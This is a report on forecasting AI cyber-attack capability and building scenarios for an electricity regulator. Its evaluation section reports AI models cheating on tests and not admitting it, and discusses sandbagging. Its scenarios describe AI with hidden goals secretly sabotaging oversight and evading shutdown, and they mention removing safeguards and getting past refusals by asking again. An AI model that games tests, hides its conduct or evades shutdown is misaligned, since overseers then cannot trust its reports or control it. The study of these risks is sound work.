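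The early doublings may also have been easier than the later ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the Government Office for Science's example, almost three of the 7.5 doublings were below 30 minutes. This is a good reason not to assume that the three-month rate is constant.

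The slower rate can mislead too. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the trend since 2019 implied, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March she thought this much too low. METR's November update put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, according to Faisal. AISI had published tests of that model by late September, seven months after the 12-hour estimate. Over that period, the three-month rate would give about 58 hours and the eight-month rate about 22, so a working week falls between them. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

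Projecting a date instead of a level can help. If the team thinks an attack on a network company resembles a 20-hour task, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach that level in about two months at the fast rate and six months at the slow one. In either case, the regulator should prepare now. For a 180-hour task, the dates would be 12 and 31 months away, and the choice of rate could change the decision, so the team should show both dates.

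### Tasks that become too easy

Errors that affect every model about equally move the whole line up or down but don't change the doubling time. Errors that are larger for newer models are worse because they change the slope, which is the part the team wants to project.

A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful for measuring a model's time horizon when models start to pass nearly all of them. Evaluators find the horizon by looking for the task length at which a model begins to fail, so for a model that hardly fails they can give a lower limit but not much of an upper one. AISI's cyber set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which took 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. METR likewise warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

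The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, but timing people on long tasks is expensive. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31. The larger set narrowed the error ranges, but METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again, with tasks that would take people far longer. A regulator's team should look for older models' results on the new tasks before comparing figures from before and after such a change.

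### Tests that draw out too little

Capability elicitation means getting a model to do as well as it can on a test. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model, which raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's best scaffold could also match the result of an ordinary one using about 13% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

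The number of tokens that evaluators allow has an even larger effect. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when it raised the limit to 50 million, one recent model's 80% horizon went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest ones first.

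Newer models also made better use of the extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher token limit. A doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower limit would therefore fall to about 2.9 months at the higher one. AISI concluded that the doubling time depends partly on the evaluator's token budget.

A threat assessment should generally use the results from the higher token limit because attackers can afford it. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, far less than a typical ransom. The lower limit is still useful for comparing a new model with an old one that AISI never tested at 50 million tokens.

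### Models that cheat or hold back

A model can also score too high by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts, as R&D World reported:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
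| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The case also shows how much evaluators depend on developers, since OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat at least some of the time in AISI's cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the test software. The models often didn't admit this when asked. AISI reads the transcripts to keep cheating out of its published scores, and it doesn't know of any that got through. Excluding these attempts makes sense for measuring skill at the intended task. But AISI should also record what an agent achieves by cheating, because a real attacker doesn't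 care whether the agent breaks the rules.

If newer models deliberately underperformed on tests more often than older ones, the measured trend in capability would be slower than the real one. Evaluators call this behaviour sandbagging, and they could correct for it only if they knew how often it happened. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model that wrote of an intention to underperform, though a few noticed the test and behaved differently. Its methods for detecting sandbagging were less accurate on harder tasks.

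### Models that the trend leaves out

METR tells readers not to treat its figures as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited staff, each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and its public estimates cover only public models. As of May 2026, its page had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Developers usually train and test a model for some time before releasing it. If that delay were always six months, a trend based on released models would run six months behind but still have the right slope. If developers began to hold their best models back for longer, perhaps because the models were dangerous, the public trend would flatten even though the best unreleased models kept improving. A team that saw the trend slow down would need to check for this before telling the regulator that the danger was growing more slowly.

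Models can also improve without a new release. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and then a later one, which was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks AISI had at the time. Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, was the more important of the two for the electricity regulator. The later version solved it in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

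### Tidy tests and real networks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and definite right answers. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when people judged all of their work instead of running an automatic check. METR's November update included jobs that need more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

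This criticism applies less to cyber attacks than to most other work. An agent can usually tell whether a password worked or a program ran, and AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work. METR's human testers also start without any background knowledge, much like an intruder in an unfamiliar network. The larger differences between AISI's simulations and a real company network are in the defences, as older simulations had weak security and nobody watching for intruders.

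AISI has since built harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That record makes a true success rate much below 75% unlikely under the same conditions.

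Those conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching. An attacker would have to get past the safeguards on the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but could probably do so easily on a future open-weight model of similar ability. The electricity regulator can reasonably raise its estimate for attacks on office networks that aren't monitored round the clock. It has less reason to do so for companies whose staff would notice an intruder within five hours, and it can run exercises to find out which companies those are.

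### Whether progress itself is speeding up

A straight line on these charts already means exponential growth. In autumn 2026, leading developers' own records gave conflicting signs of whether progress had become faster still. In October, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of capability was still rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In November, METR claimed in a heavily redacted study that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reported. Later that month, METR published a calculation about pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* used OpenAI's records to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times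 faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Both results could be right, because one company may have found improvements that another hadn't. The companies also measured different things. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and nobody can convert that directly into the chance that a model could break into a network. Google DeepMind chose what went into its index and how to scale it, so some dangerous skill might be rising rapidly even when the trend on the index is "steady". Each company also decided what to publish.

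OpenAI's figures give regulators good reason to test their plans against a faster rate than any evaluator has yet measured for cyber tasks, but the figures are too indirect to replace AISI's estimate as the main case.

### The lag of open-weight models

Most attackers can't get an unreleased model, and a closed one has safeguards and a developer who may notice misuse. The date a similar open-weight model appears may therefore matter more to a network company than the date of the original. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

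AISI estimated this range by matching each open model to a closed model with similar performance. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On AISI's simulated networks, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the main simulated network, trailing another closed model released seven months before it. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, but they are closer to a real attack. A cautious team might therefore use the longer lag for complete intrusions and the shorter one for single steps.

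Safeguards hardly hindered these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got around the refusals by asking again. The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' listed prices, a run that cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Open models can fall further behind in ability even as their lag in months shrinks. If the length of the tasks that the best closed models can handle doubles every eight months, a six-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If it doubles every three months, a lag of only four months means tasks 2.5 times as long. Defenders would then have less time to prepare, even though the gap in ability had grown.

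If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models about as capable as GPT-6 Astra would arrive roughly between January and April 2027, counting from AISI's published test in September. That is well over a year before the electricity regulator's period ends. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed ones made in spring 2026. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading US closed models on cyber tasks.

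### Counts of real attacks

The NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to 31 August 2026. It gave support in 337 incidents and classed 80 as nationally significant, compared with 89 and then 204 in the two previous years. Over those two years, the length of cyber task that AI could complete grew about eightfold even at AISI's slower rate, yet the latest count of nationally significant incidents was lower than either earlier count.

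Three incident counts that vary this much are not enough to fit a trend. If incidents happened independently, chance would rarely move a count of 80 by more than about 18 in either direction, so the rise to 204 and the fall back to 80 probably had other causes. Attackers may have chosen different targets, one campaign may have hit many organisations in the same year, or the NCSC may have changed how it classified incidents. The team would have to ask the NCSC which explanation is correct.

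The counts suggest that more capable models don't automatically lead to more serious attacks. The NCSC also found that most successful attacks used familiar methods, so many criminals evidently don't need the latest AI. Some attackers may have used AI to carry out these methods faster, which would look the same to an investigator. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will mainly increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals.

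The counts are much weaker evidence about the next two years. They stop in August 2026, before AISI had published any results for GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight equivalents of the models that made such large jumps in April would have begun to appear only around then, by AISI's estimate of the lag. Criminals also need time to adopt a new tool, and victims need time to notice. The NCSC doesn't seem very reassured by the lower count. In December, its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in frontier AI changes the calculation of risk for every organisation.

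### Late and missing reports

Reports often arrive long after an attack, which makes the most recent period look better than it was. Suppose that attacks grow by 20% every quarter, and that victims report half of them in the same quarter, 30% in the next and 20% in the one after that. An analyst who counts the reports at the end of the year would see this:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
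|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that took place | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 |
| Attacks reported by the end of the year | 100 | 120 | 115 | 86 |
| Attacks reported in the quarter they took place | 50 | 60 | 72 | 86 |

Attacks rose all year, although the reports appear to show a peak in spring followed by a fall. The analyst can correct this by comparing only attacks that victims reported within the same length of time, as in the last row, which shows the true growth of 20%. This works only if the records include the dates of both the attack and the report, and if victims' reporting habits stay the same.

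Victims' reporting habits may change. A company that fears for its share price may keep quiet about an attack, while one that wants help from the NCSC will report it. If a new law raised the share of victims who report from 30% to 45%, the count would rise by half even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Better detection tools would also raise the count. If attackers became better at hiding, possibly with AI's help, the count would fall even as the danger grew.

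AI's role in attacks is even harder to measure, because investigators often can't tell whether attackers used AI unless the developer of a closed model finds evidence in its records. A rising share of attacks labelled "AI-enabled" in a database may only mean that more investigators have started to look for AI.

Successful attacks on the grid are so rare that the electricity regulator could wait a decade without seeing a trend. Intrusions that companies stop in time are more common, and the regulator could ask every network company to record them in the same way. Each record would include how and when the intruder got in, how far it went, and when the company noticed and reported it. If intruders were getting further into the office networks each year, the regulator would see this before anyone lost power.

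## Building scenarios

The electricity regulator can use measured trends to estimate how capable AI agents will be in a year or two. Those trends don't show who will have the agents in 2030, whether network companies will use AI to defend themselves, or how well governments will cooperate. These things affect one another, and most have no growth rate to project. The regulator's team needs scenarios for the years after 2028, and it can start from a published set.

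### From 32 futures to five

Officials wrote the first British set of scenarios quickly in 2023, for that November's AI Safety Summit, with help from more than 70 experts. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes the process.

They first looked for critical uncertainties. Research and workshops gave them 27 smaller uncertainties, which they grouped into five broad ones. They then gave each of the five two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030:

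| Uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI responds to requests, and people oversee it | AI sets its own goals, improves itself and acts without human input |
| Access | A few large companies control the best models | Start-ups and open-source developers run their own |
| Safety | Safety measures keep up with progress | Safety measures lag, but people put AI into critical systems anyway |
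| Use | People and businesses use AI for many daily tasks | Few AI products attract anyone, and the public distrusts them |
| Global cooperation | Countries align their rules and share resources | Countries go separate ways, and conflict disrupts supplies |

GO-Science gave each of five uncertainties two possible outcomes, which produced 32 possible futures. It admitted that this was an "unrealistically binary simplification", but accepted it to keep the numbers manageable and put the detail back later. The team removed the futures whose outcomes didn't fit together, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough, and the officials wrote a full narrative for each.

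Nobody voted on likelihood, so the eight rejected scenarios may be just as likely as the five chosen ones. The officials also left out any largely benign scenario because they wanted policymakers to have problems to solve. Readers therefore cannot infer how likely a bleak future is from the fact that all five look bleak.

### Ruling out futures two outcomes at a time

The team used morphological analysis to narrow 32 futures to 13. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed this method for problems with many connected parts that are hard to quantify. Instead of judging whole futures, experts judge whether two outcomes could occur together. Five uncertainties form 10 pairs (5 × 4 ÷ 2), and each pair can turn out in four ways, so the experts make 40 judgements.

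That is more judgements than there are futures, but each is much easier because an expert considers only two outcomes at once. The method also saves work on larger problems. Ten uncertainties with four outcomes each would give more than a million futures but only 720 pairs of outcomes to judge.

A single judgement can remove many futures. Suppose the experts decide that people would never leave a self-improving AI largely unused, so they rule out every future that combines the higher extreme of capability with low use. The other three uncertainties can still turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so this removes eight of the 32 futures. A second exclusion often removes fewer than eight more, because it may cover some of the same futures.

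If the experts excluded only pairs, they needed at least four exclusions to cut the 32 futures to 13, so as few as four of the 40 judgements could have decided which 19 futures they dropped. GO-Science's methodology chapter doesn't list the excluded pairs, so readers can't check the exclusions or see which futures each one removed.

Analysts may exclude a combination because its outcomes contradict each other, because the outcomes are compatible in theory but implausible in practice, or because of their own values or purposes. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) allows this last, "normative" kind of exclusion but warns analysts to use it with care and label it clearly. The checks also test whether the concepts themselves are clear, as *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) explains. If two experts can't agree on whether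 a pair is possible, they may be using the same words for different things.

### The five scenarios of 2026

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a revised set of scenarios, produced with AISI and DSIT. The scenarios now use six uncertainties, because job losses are treated separately from adoption, and each is scored from 1 to 5. Each scale covers the range that is plausible by 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than in 2026, and some malicious use remains at a security score of 5.

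Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, with 375 pairs of outcomes to judge, but the officials had earlier scenarios to work from. They rewrote four of these and added Augmented Growth to give a better balance of risks and opportunities.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
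| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same low score for capability but very different scores for security. In Slow Burn, AI-enabled attacks are common, but defenders also use AI to find and fix software flaws, and new software has far fewer of them. AI agents sometimes delete the wrong documents or fall under an attacker's control, but this causes little damage. Public trust suffers more, because hostile states use AI agents to talk to voters before elections.

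In the Open Frontier scenario, anyone can download models nearly as good as the best closed ones and remove their safeguards. Criminals and states use them to automate cyber campaigns lasting weeks, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. Hostile actors disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators also sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, evade shutdown and cause outages. This scenario is especially relevant to electricity regulators, who could face these threats even if AI progress slows.

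Augmented Growth has the highest score for security. Dangerous incidents have pushed developers to make AI safer, defensive AI stops most large attacks, and developers can partly check how a model reasons. But many workers can't do their jobs without AI and struggle when it fails. A network company in this scenario might suffer few attacks but have hardly anyone able to run its network by hand. The officials discuss this weakness under job losses, so it doesn't lower the security score.

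Transformation Economy scores 4 for security, mainly because AI systems generally do what their operators intend. Serious misuse continues, and open-weight models about 18 months behind the best ones still help attackers considerably. Companies have quickly built AI into critical infrastructure, so a successful attack can do more damage. Most users also depend on models from two American developers.

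In Take-Off, the leading AI system has acquired hidden goals during training and now controls critical systems. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its freedom. Incidents look isolated and repairs seem to succeed, so a regulator's incident log could look reassuring until a disaster. Criminals might pose less of a threat than in Open Frontier, because notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models and the public gets new models about six months late.

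A regulator shouldn't rank these scenarios by their security scores, because the score combines misuse with loss of control, which call for different measures, and leaves out dependence on AI. The two sets' scores aren't comparable either, because in 2023 the officials counted misuse under the use of AI instead of under safety.

### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If each of a scenario's six scores had a 50% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, all six would be right less than 2% of the time. A manager who saw "2%" next to Open Frontier might ignore it, even though the danger it illustrates, of capable open-weight models and defenders who can't keep up, could be far more likely than that exact set of scores. If one scenario had a much higher figure than the rest, the manager might plan only for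 that one.

When a report gives no probabilities for its scenarios, readers tend to supply their own. They may, for example, mistake the middle scenario for the official forecast, although the order of the scenarios does not support this.

### Why they assume no British policy response

The officials left British policy out of the scenarios so that regulators could use them to test policies fairly. Suppose the officials had written a scenario in which Britain orders network companies to separate their office and control networks, and attacks on the grid then fall. A regulator that tested the same order against this scenario would find that it worked, but only because the officials had decided that it would.

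GO-Science called it implausible that the UK government would do nothing before 2030, and leaving Britain out of the scenarios completely also proved hard. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the "Five Eyes" intelligence allies, which include Britain, have agreed safety standards for the most capable AI. A team using that scenario to test a new rule for AI developers would first have to decide how much of the rule those standards already cover.

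The electricity regulator should also include in every scenario the measures that companies have already promised, because its question assumes them. Otherwise it could credit a new order with benefits that customers would have had anyway.

### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, produced a simpler set for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They varied one main thing, the speed of progress in AI's abilities, and used evidence up to October 2025. To make the four trajectories concrete, they projected the length of software task that an agent could finish half the time in mid-2030:

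| Trajectory | Assumption about task length | Result for mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | It levels off at twice the 2025 figure | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Progress continues | It keeps doubling at the same rate | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month |

(METR's estimate of 12 hours for February 2026 is already three times the first result.)

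Hobbs and colleagues also scored each trajectory on nine abilities, such as problem solving and handling objects, and wrote eight variants in which some abilities develop differently from the rest. In one variant, "Digital-Only AI", AI is very good with computers but poor at physical tasks. This would be bad for an electricity network because AI could help an attacker reach the machines that control it but couldn't send a robot to repair a substation.

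The scenarios have no probabilities attached, but nine specialists described in interviews what they expected. They mostly described abilities that matched the two middle trajectories, though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Their answers give a regulator some idea of where to start, but nine interviews are too few to turn into percentages.

The OECD set covers what AI can do, but not who has it, how they misuse it or how well others defend themselves. The electricity regulator could use it to choose how capable an attacker's tools should be in a scenario, but would need another source to decide whether a ransomware group could get those tools.

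### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, focuses more on who controls AI. It arranges five scenarios by whether AI speeds up its own development or progress is more gradual, and by whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings, and the stories run to about 2029.

The two axes simplify a larger analysis. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, each of which either happens or doesn't. That gives 512 combinations. Its researchers reduced these by examining pairs and groups of three, then sorted the rest into about ten types. They also published a definition of every factor. For example, safeguards against misuse count as sufficient if they prevent misuse that kills more than a million people, does over $100 billion of economic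 damage or changes an election result by more than 3%. A regional blackout would probably be too small to count, so a scenario with "sufficient" safeguards could still include several.

The researchers also explained why they excluded some futures. They left out those in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and they wanted fewer scenarios. This is close to what Ritchey calls a normative exclusion, and they labelled it properly. Still, someone who read only the finished scenarios could conclude that powerful open-weight models always lead to large-scale misuse.

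Another exclusion is harder to follow. The researchers ruled out futures in which there is no international agreement, one developer leads all others by at least a year, and America has only a "narrow" lead over China. Their list defines a narrow lead as less than a year, which makes the exclusion reasonable if the leading developer is American. But their explanation of the exclusion defines it as at least a year, in which case the two leads could easily coexist. Pairwise checks should expose unclear concepts like this one.

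The ending in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) most relevant to a network company is "Decentralised Mayhem". In late 2027 an American company releases an open-weight model almost as good as the best closed one, with new safeguards that are hard to remove. Researchers break the safeguards by December. Hackers then run so many copies of the model that they overwhelm smaller companies and local governments, even though the model's ideas are shallow. Closed models built for cyber defence reach the market only in mid-2028, which gives the attackers about six months' head start.

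In this story, the EU gives its cybersecurity agency emergency powers, and Europe, America and China ban the publication of large models. These policies make the story more realistic than one without any, but less useful for testing such a ban, because its timing is already fixed. The Centre's nine factors leave out how quickly people adopt AI and how well developers protect their models from theft. A regulator worried about slow-moving network companies or stolen weights would have to add these factors.

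Decentralised Mayhem resembles Open Frontier, but this is weak evidence that either scenario is right. The Centre's researchers were encouraged by the British government's use of the same method. Hobbs was among the experts who reviewed or advised on the 2026 British scenarios, and one of the OECD's nine interviewees worked at AISI, which helped produce them. These people read and correct one another's work, which probably improves it but also spreads the same assumptions.

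### Scenarios of a world and scenarios of an incident

All the scenarios so far describe a world, the conditions in which everyone will have to work for several years. An incident scenario describes one event, with a time, a place, and people who have to respond. A regulator can use a world scenario to test whether a rule would still make sense in 2030, and an incident scenario to test whether a control room could cope on a particular night.

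An incident scenario is also narrower than a threat model. A threat model of a ransomware attack covers any group that follows certain steps, while an incident scenario follows one group through those steps, hour by hour. The team should keep the kinds of scenario separate in its assessment. Readers who mistake an incident scenario for a world scenario may expect the incident to happen everywhere, and those who make the opposite mistake may wait for a single dramatic event and miss a gradual change.

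The Government Office for Science wrote its scenarios for the whole government and encourages each department to add its own details. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how the health system would use it. It took the three scenarios with the most capable AI, extended them further into the future, and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others.

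That choice suits a department mainly interested in using advanced AI, but it would be a mistake for a regulator worried about attacks, because it leaves out Open Frontier, the scenario in which attackers gain the clearest advantage over defenders. The electricity regulator should choose scenarios by how they would affect the grid, regardless of their capability scores.

### An invented incident in two worlds

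This incident is invented, including every time and number. On Tuesday 15 January 2030, a ransomware group attacks Britain's electricity network companies through a newly published flaw in software that all the companies use. The group has the same plan in both worlds.

| Time | In Open Frontier | In Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The group's agents use an open-weight model nearly as good as any in the world | The agents use an open-weight model 18 months behind the best |
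| 02:30 | They get into the office networks of three companies | They get into the office network of one company |
| 02:34 | Nobody notices | The company's AI defences spot them and shut them out |
| 05:00 | They reach the control machines of one company | The developer of the company's AI suspends its agents at every British network company until it has checked them |
| 06:15 | They cut off 80,000 customers and demand money | No customer has lost power |
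| 07:30 | Engineers drive to the substations. The other two companies have intruders of their own and can't lend staff | A tree falls on a line. The suspended agents would have rerouted the power in seconds, but the four people on duty haven't done this by hand for two years, and 60,000 customers lose power |
| 15:00 | The last customers get their power back, after almost nine hours | Most customers are still waiting |
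| 21:30 | | The last customers get their power back, after 14 hours |

The attackers did much better in Open Frontier, but customers waited longer in Transformation Economy, even though it has the higher security score. Faster patching might have kept the attackers out in Open Frontier. In Transformation Economy, the company's defences worked, but it still couldn't run its network without AI.

The second column also shows that the regulator's question, how likely it is that "a cyber attack will cut power" to at least 50,000 customers for six hours or more, is ambiguous. In Transformation Economy, the attack failed, and a precaution and a tree caused the blackout. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether this counts, so the team should settle the wording before anyone estimates a probability.

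The team can use an invented incident to decide what to find out, but not to estimate how likely a real one is. In this case, the regulator could ask every network company how many of its staff can reroute power by hand and when they last practised. It could ask AI suppliers when they would suspend a service and whom they would warn. Engineers should also check each step, because a timetable can look precise and still include a step that is impossible.

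### Objections to scenarios

People tend to overestimate how likely a vivid story is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that America and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability because the extra detail made the story easier to believe, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

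The British scenarios could also seem more likely than they are. When researchers showed the 2023 scenarios to members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. Planners usually reply that several contrasting scenarios stop readers from fixing on one. That probably helps, but if all five are vivid, readers could still overestimate the likelihood of each. The team could also ask the people who will estimate probabilities to write down a first estimate before reading the scenarios.

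Another criticism is that the choice of axes hides assumptions. None of the five British scenarios of 2026 combines highly capable AI with low adoption, because the officials generally assumed that people would use AI more as it improved. They acknowledged that law, culture or restricted access might prevent this. The missing combination could be among the worst for a power network, because attackers would have agents that could work alone for weeks while cautious network companies were still deciding whether to use AI in their control rooms.

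Scenario builders can answer that every forecast makes assumptions, and that publishing a list of axes at least lets others find them. This is a good answer only if they also publish what they excluded and why. The Centre for Future Generations partly did this, so outsiders can criticise its exclusions in detail. A regulator that uses someone else's scenarios should look for combinations the set lacks and write at least one of them itself. Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has called for a more balanced mix of methods for exploring AI's future, since none can reliably predict it. Other scenario sets may also help. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, worked with the Canadian government on *AI National Security Scenarios*, which concentrates on national and global security.

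A finance director would probably object that a regulator can't set priorities without probabilities. If five scenarios all count equally, the regulator might spend as much on the least likely as on the most likely. One response is to add probabilities to the method. *AI Alternative Futures*, a project on AI risk, planned to add survey ratings of likelihood and impact to a morphological analysis. But ratings of separate outcomes don't give the probability of a combination. If experts gave a 50% chance to capable open-weight models and a 50% chance to weak defences, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 50%, depending on how the two are related.

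The regulator can make many decisions without a full set of probabilities. Some measures, such as practising manual operation, would help in every world. For a measure that helps in only one kind of world, the team can work out how likely that world would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose a measure costs £40 million and would prevent £400 million of damage, but only if open-weight models became as good and as widely used by criminals as in Open Frontier. The measure would be worth buying if the chance of this happening were above 10%. Experts who disagree on the exact figure might still agree that it is well above or well below 10%. If their estimates fall on both sides of 10%, the finance director is right, and the team has to estimate the probability properly.

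## Judging how likely and how severe a threat is

A measure may be worth taking only if a threat's probability is above some figure, such as 10%, so the team eventually has to estimate the probability and describe how bad the harm would be. British intelligence analysts express such estimates in words with agreed meanings. The officials who compile the national risk register use scores from one to five, and some researchers calculate estimates with models. The same threat can look very different depending on the method.

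### Words with agreed ranges

In 1951, American analysts warned that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that wrote the warning, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

British analysts try to avoid this with a probability yardstick, which comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the official responsible for analysts' standards across government. The NCSC uses it for every judgement in its assessments. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these ranges:

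| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express likelihood in words because most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The yardstick discourages sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which seem to express a likelihood but don't.

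Some of the terms stand for higher probabilities than a casual reader would expect. If analysts are accurate, about three in ten of the events they call "unlikely" will happen. A "realistic possibility" is nearly an even chance, though in ordinary English it could mean 10%. The ranges also have gaps between them, so an analyst who believes the chance is 22% has to choose between two terms, and no term covers exactly even odds.

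The lowest range causes regulators the most trouble. A blackout with a 1-in-25 chance and one with a 1-in-100,000 chance both count as a "remote chance", although the first is 4,000 times as likely. For rare and severe harms, the team should give a numerical probability alongside the term.

### Why confidence is a separate statement

Suppose an engineer with 20 years of weather records estimates a 30% chance that a storm will bring down a certain power line this winter. An analyst with one intercepted message estimates a 30% chance that a criminal group will attack the company that owns the line. Both events are "unlikely", but another year of weather records would hardly change the engineer's estimate, while one more message could move the analyst's to 2% or 80%.

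Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from its probability. The UK government bases the rating on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. Analysts also explain briefly where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, if possible, how to reduce it. If they used the probability to express low confidence, they might write "realistic possibility" about everything they knew little about, and readers would take it for an estimate of nearly 50%.

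Judgements about AI may never receive a high rating, however good the information, because the subject changes so quickly. In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC warned that "technical surprise is likely". In December 2026, only a month after its annual review, it described a "major step change" in AI's ability to attack.

The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also require analysts to distinguish judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. If the electricity regulator's estimate depends on the assumption that AI agents can't reliably get from the office network to the control machines, the team has to say so and work out what would follow if that assumption were wrong. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment has probability terms throughout but no published confidence ratings, so readers can't tell which of its many "highly likely" judgements is most liable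 to change.

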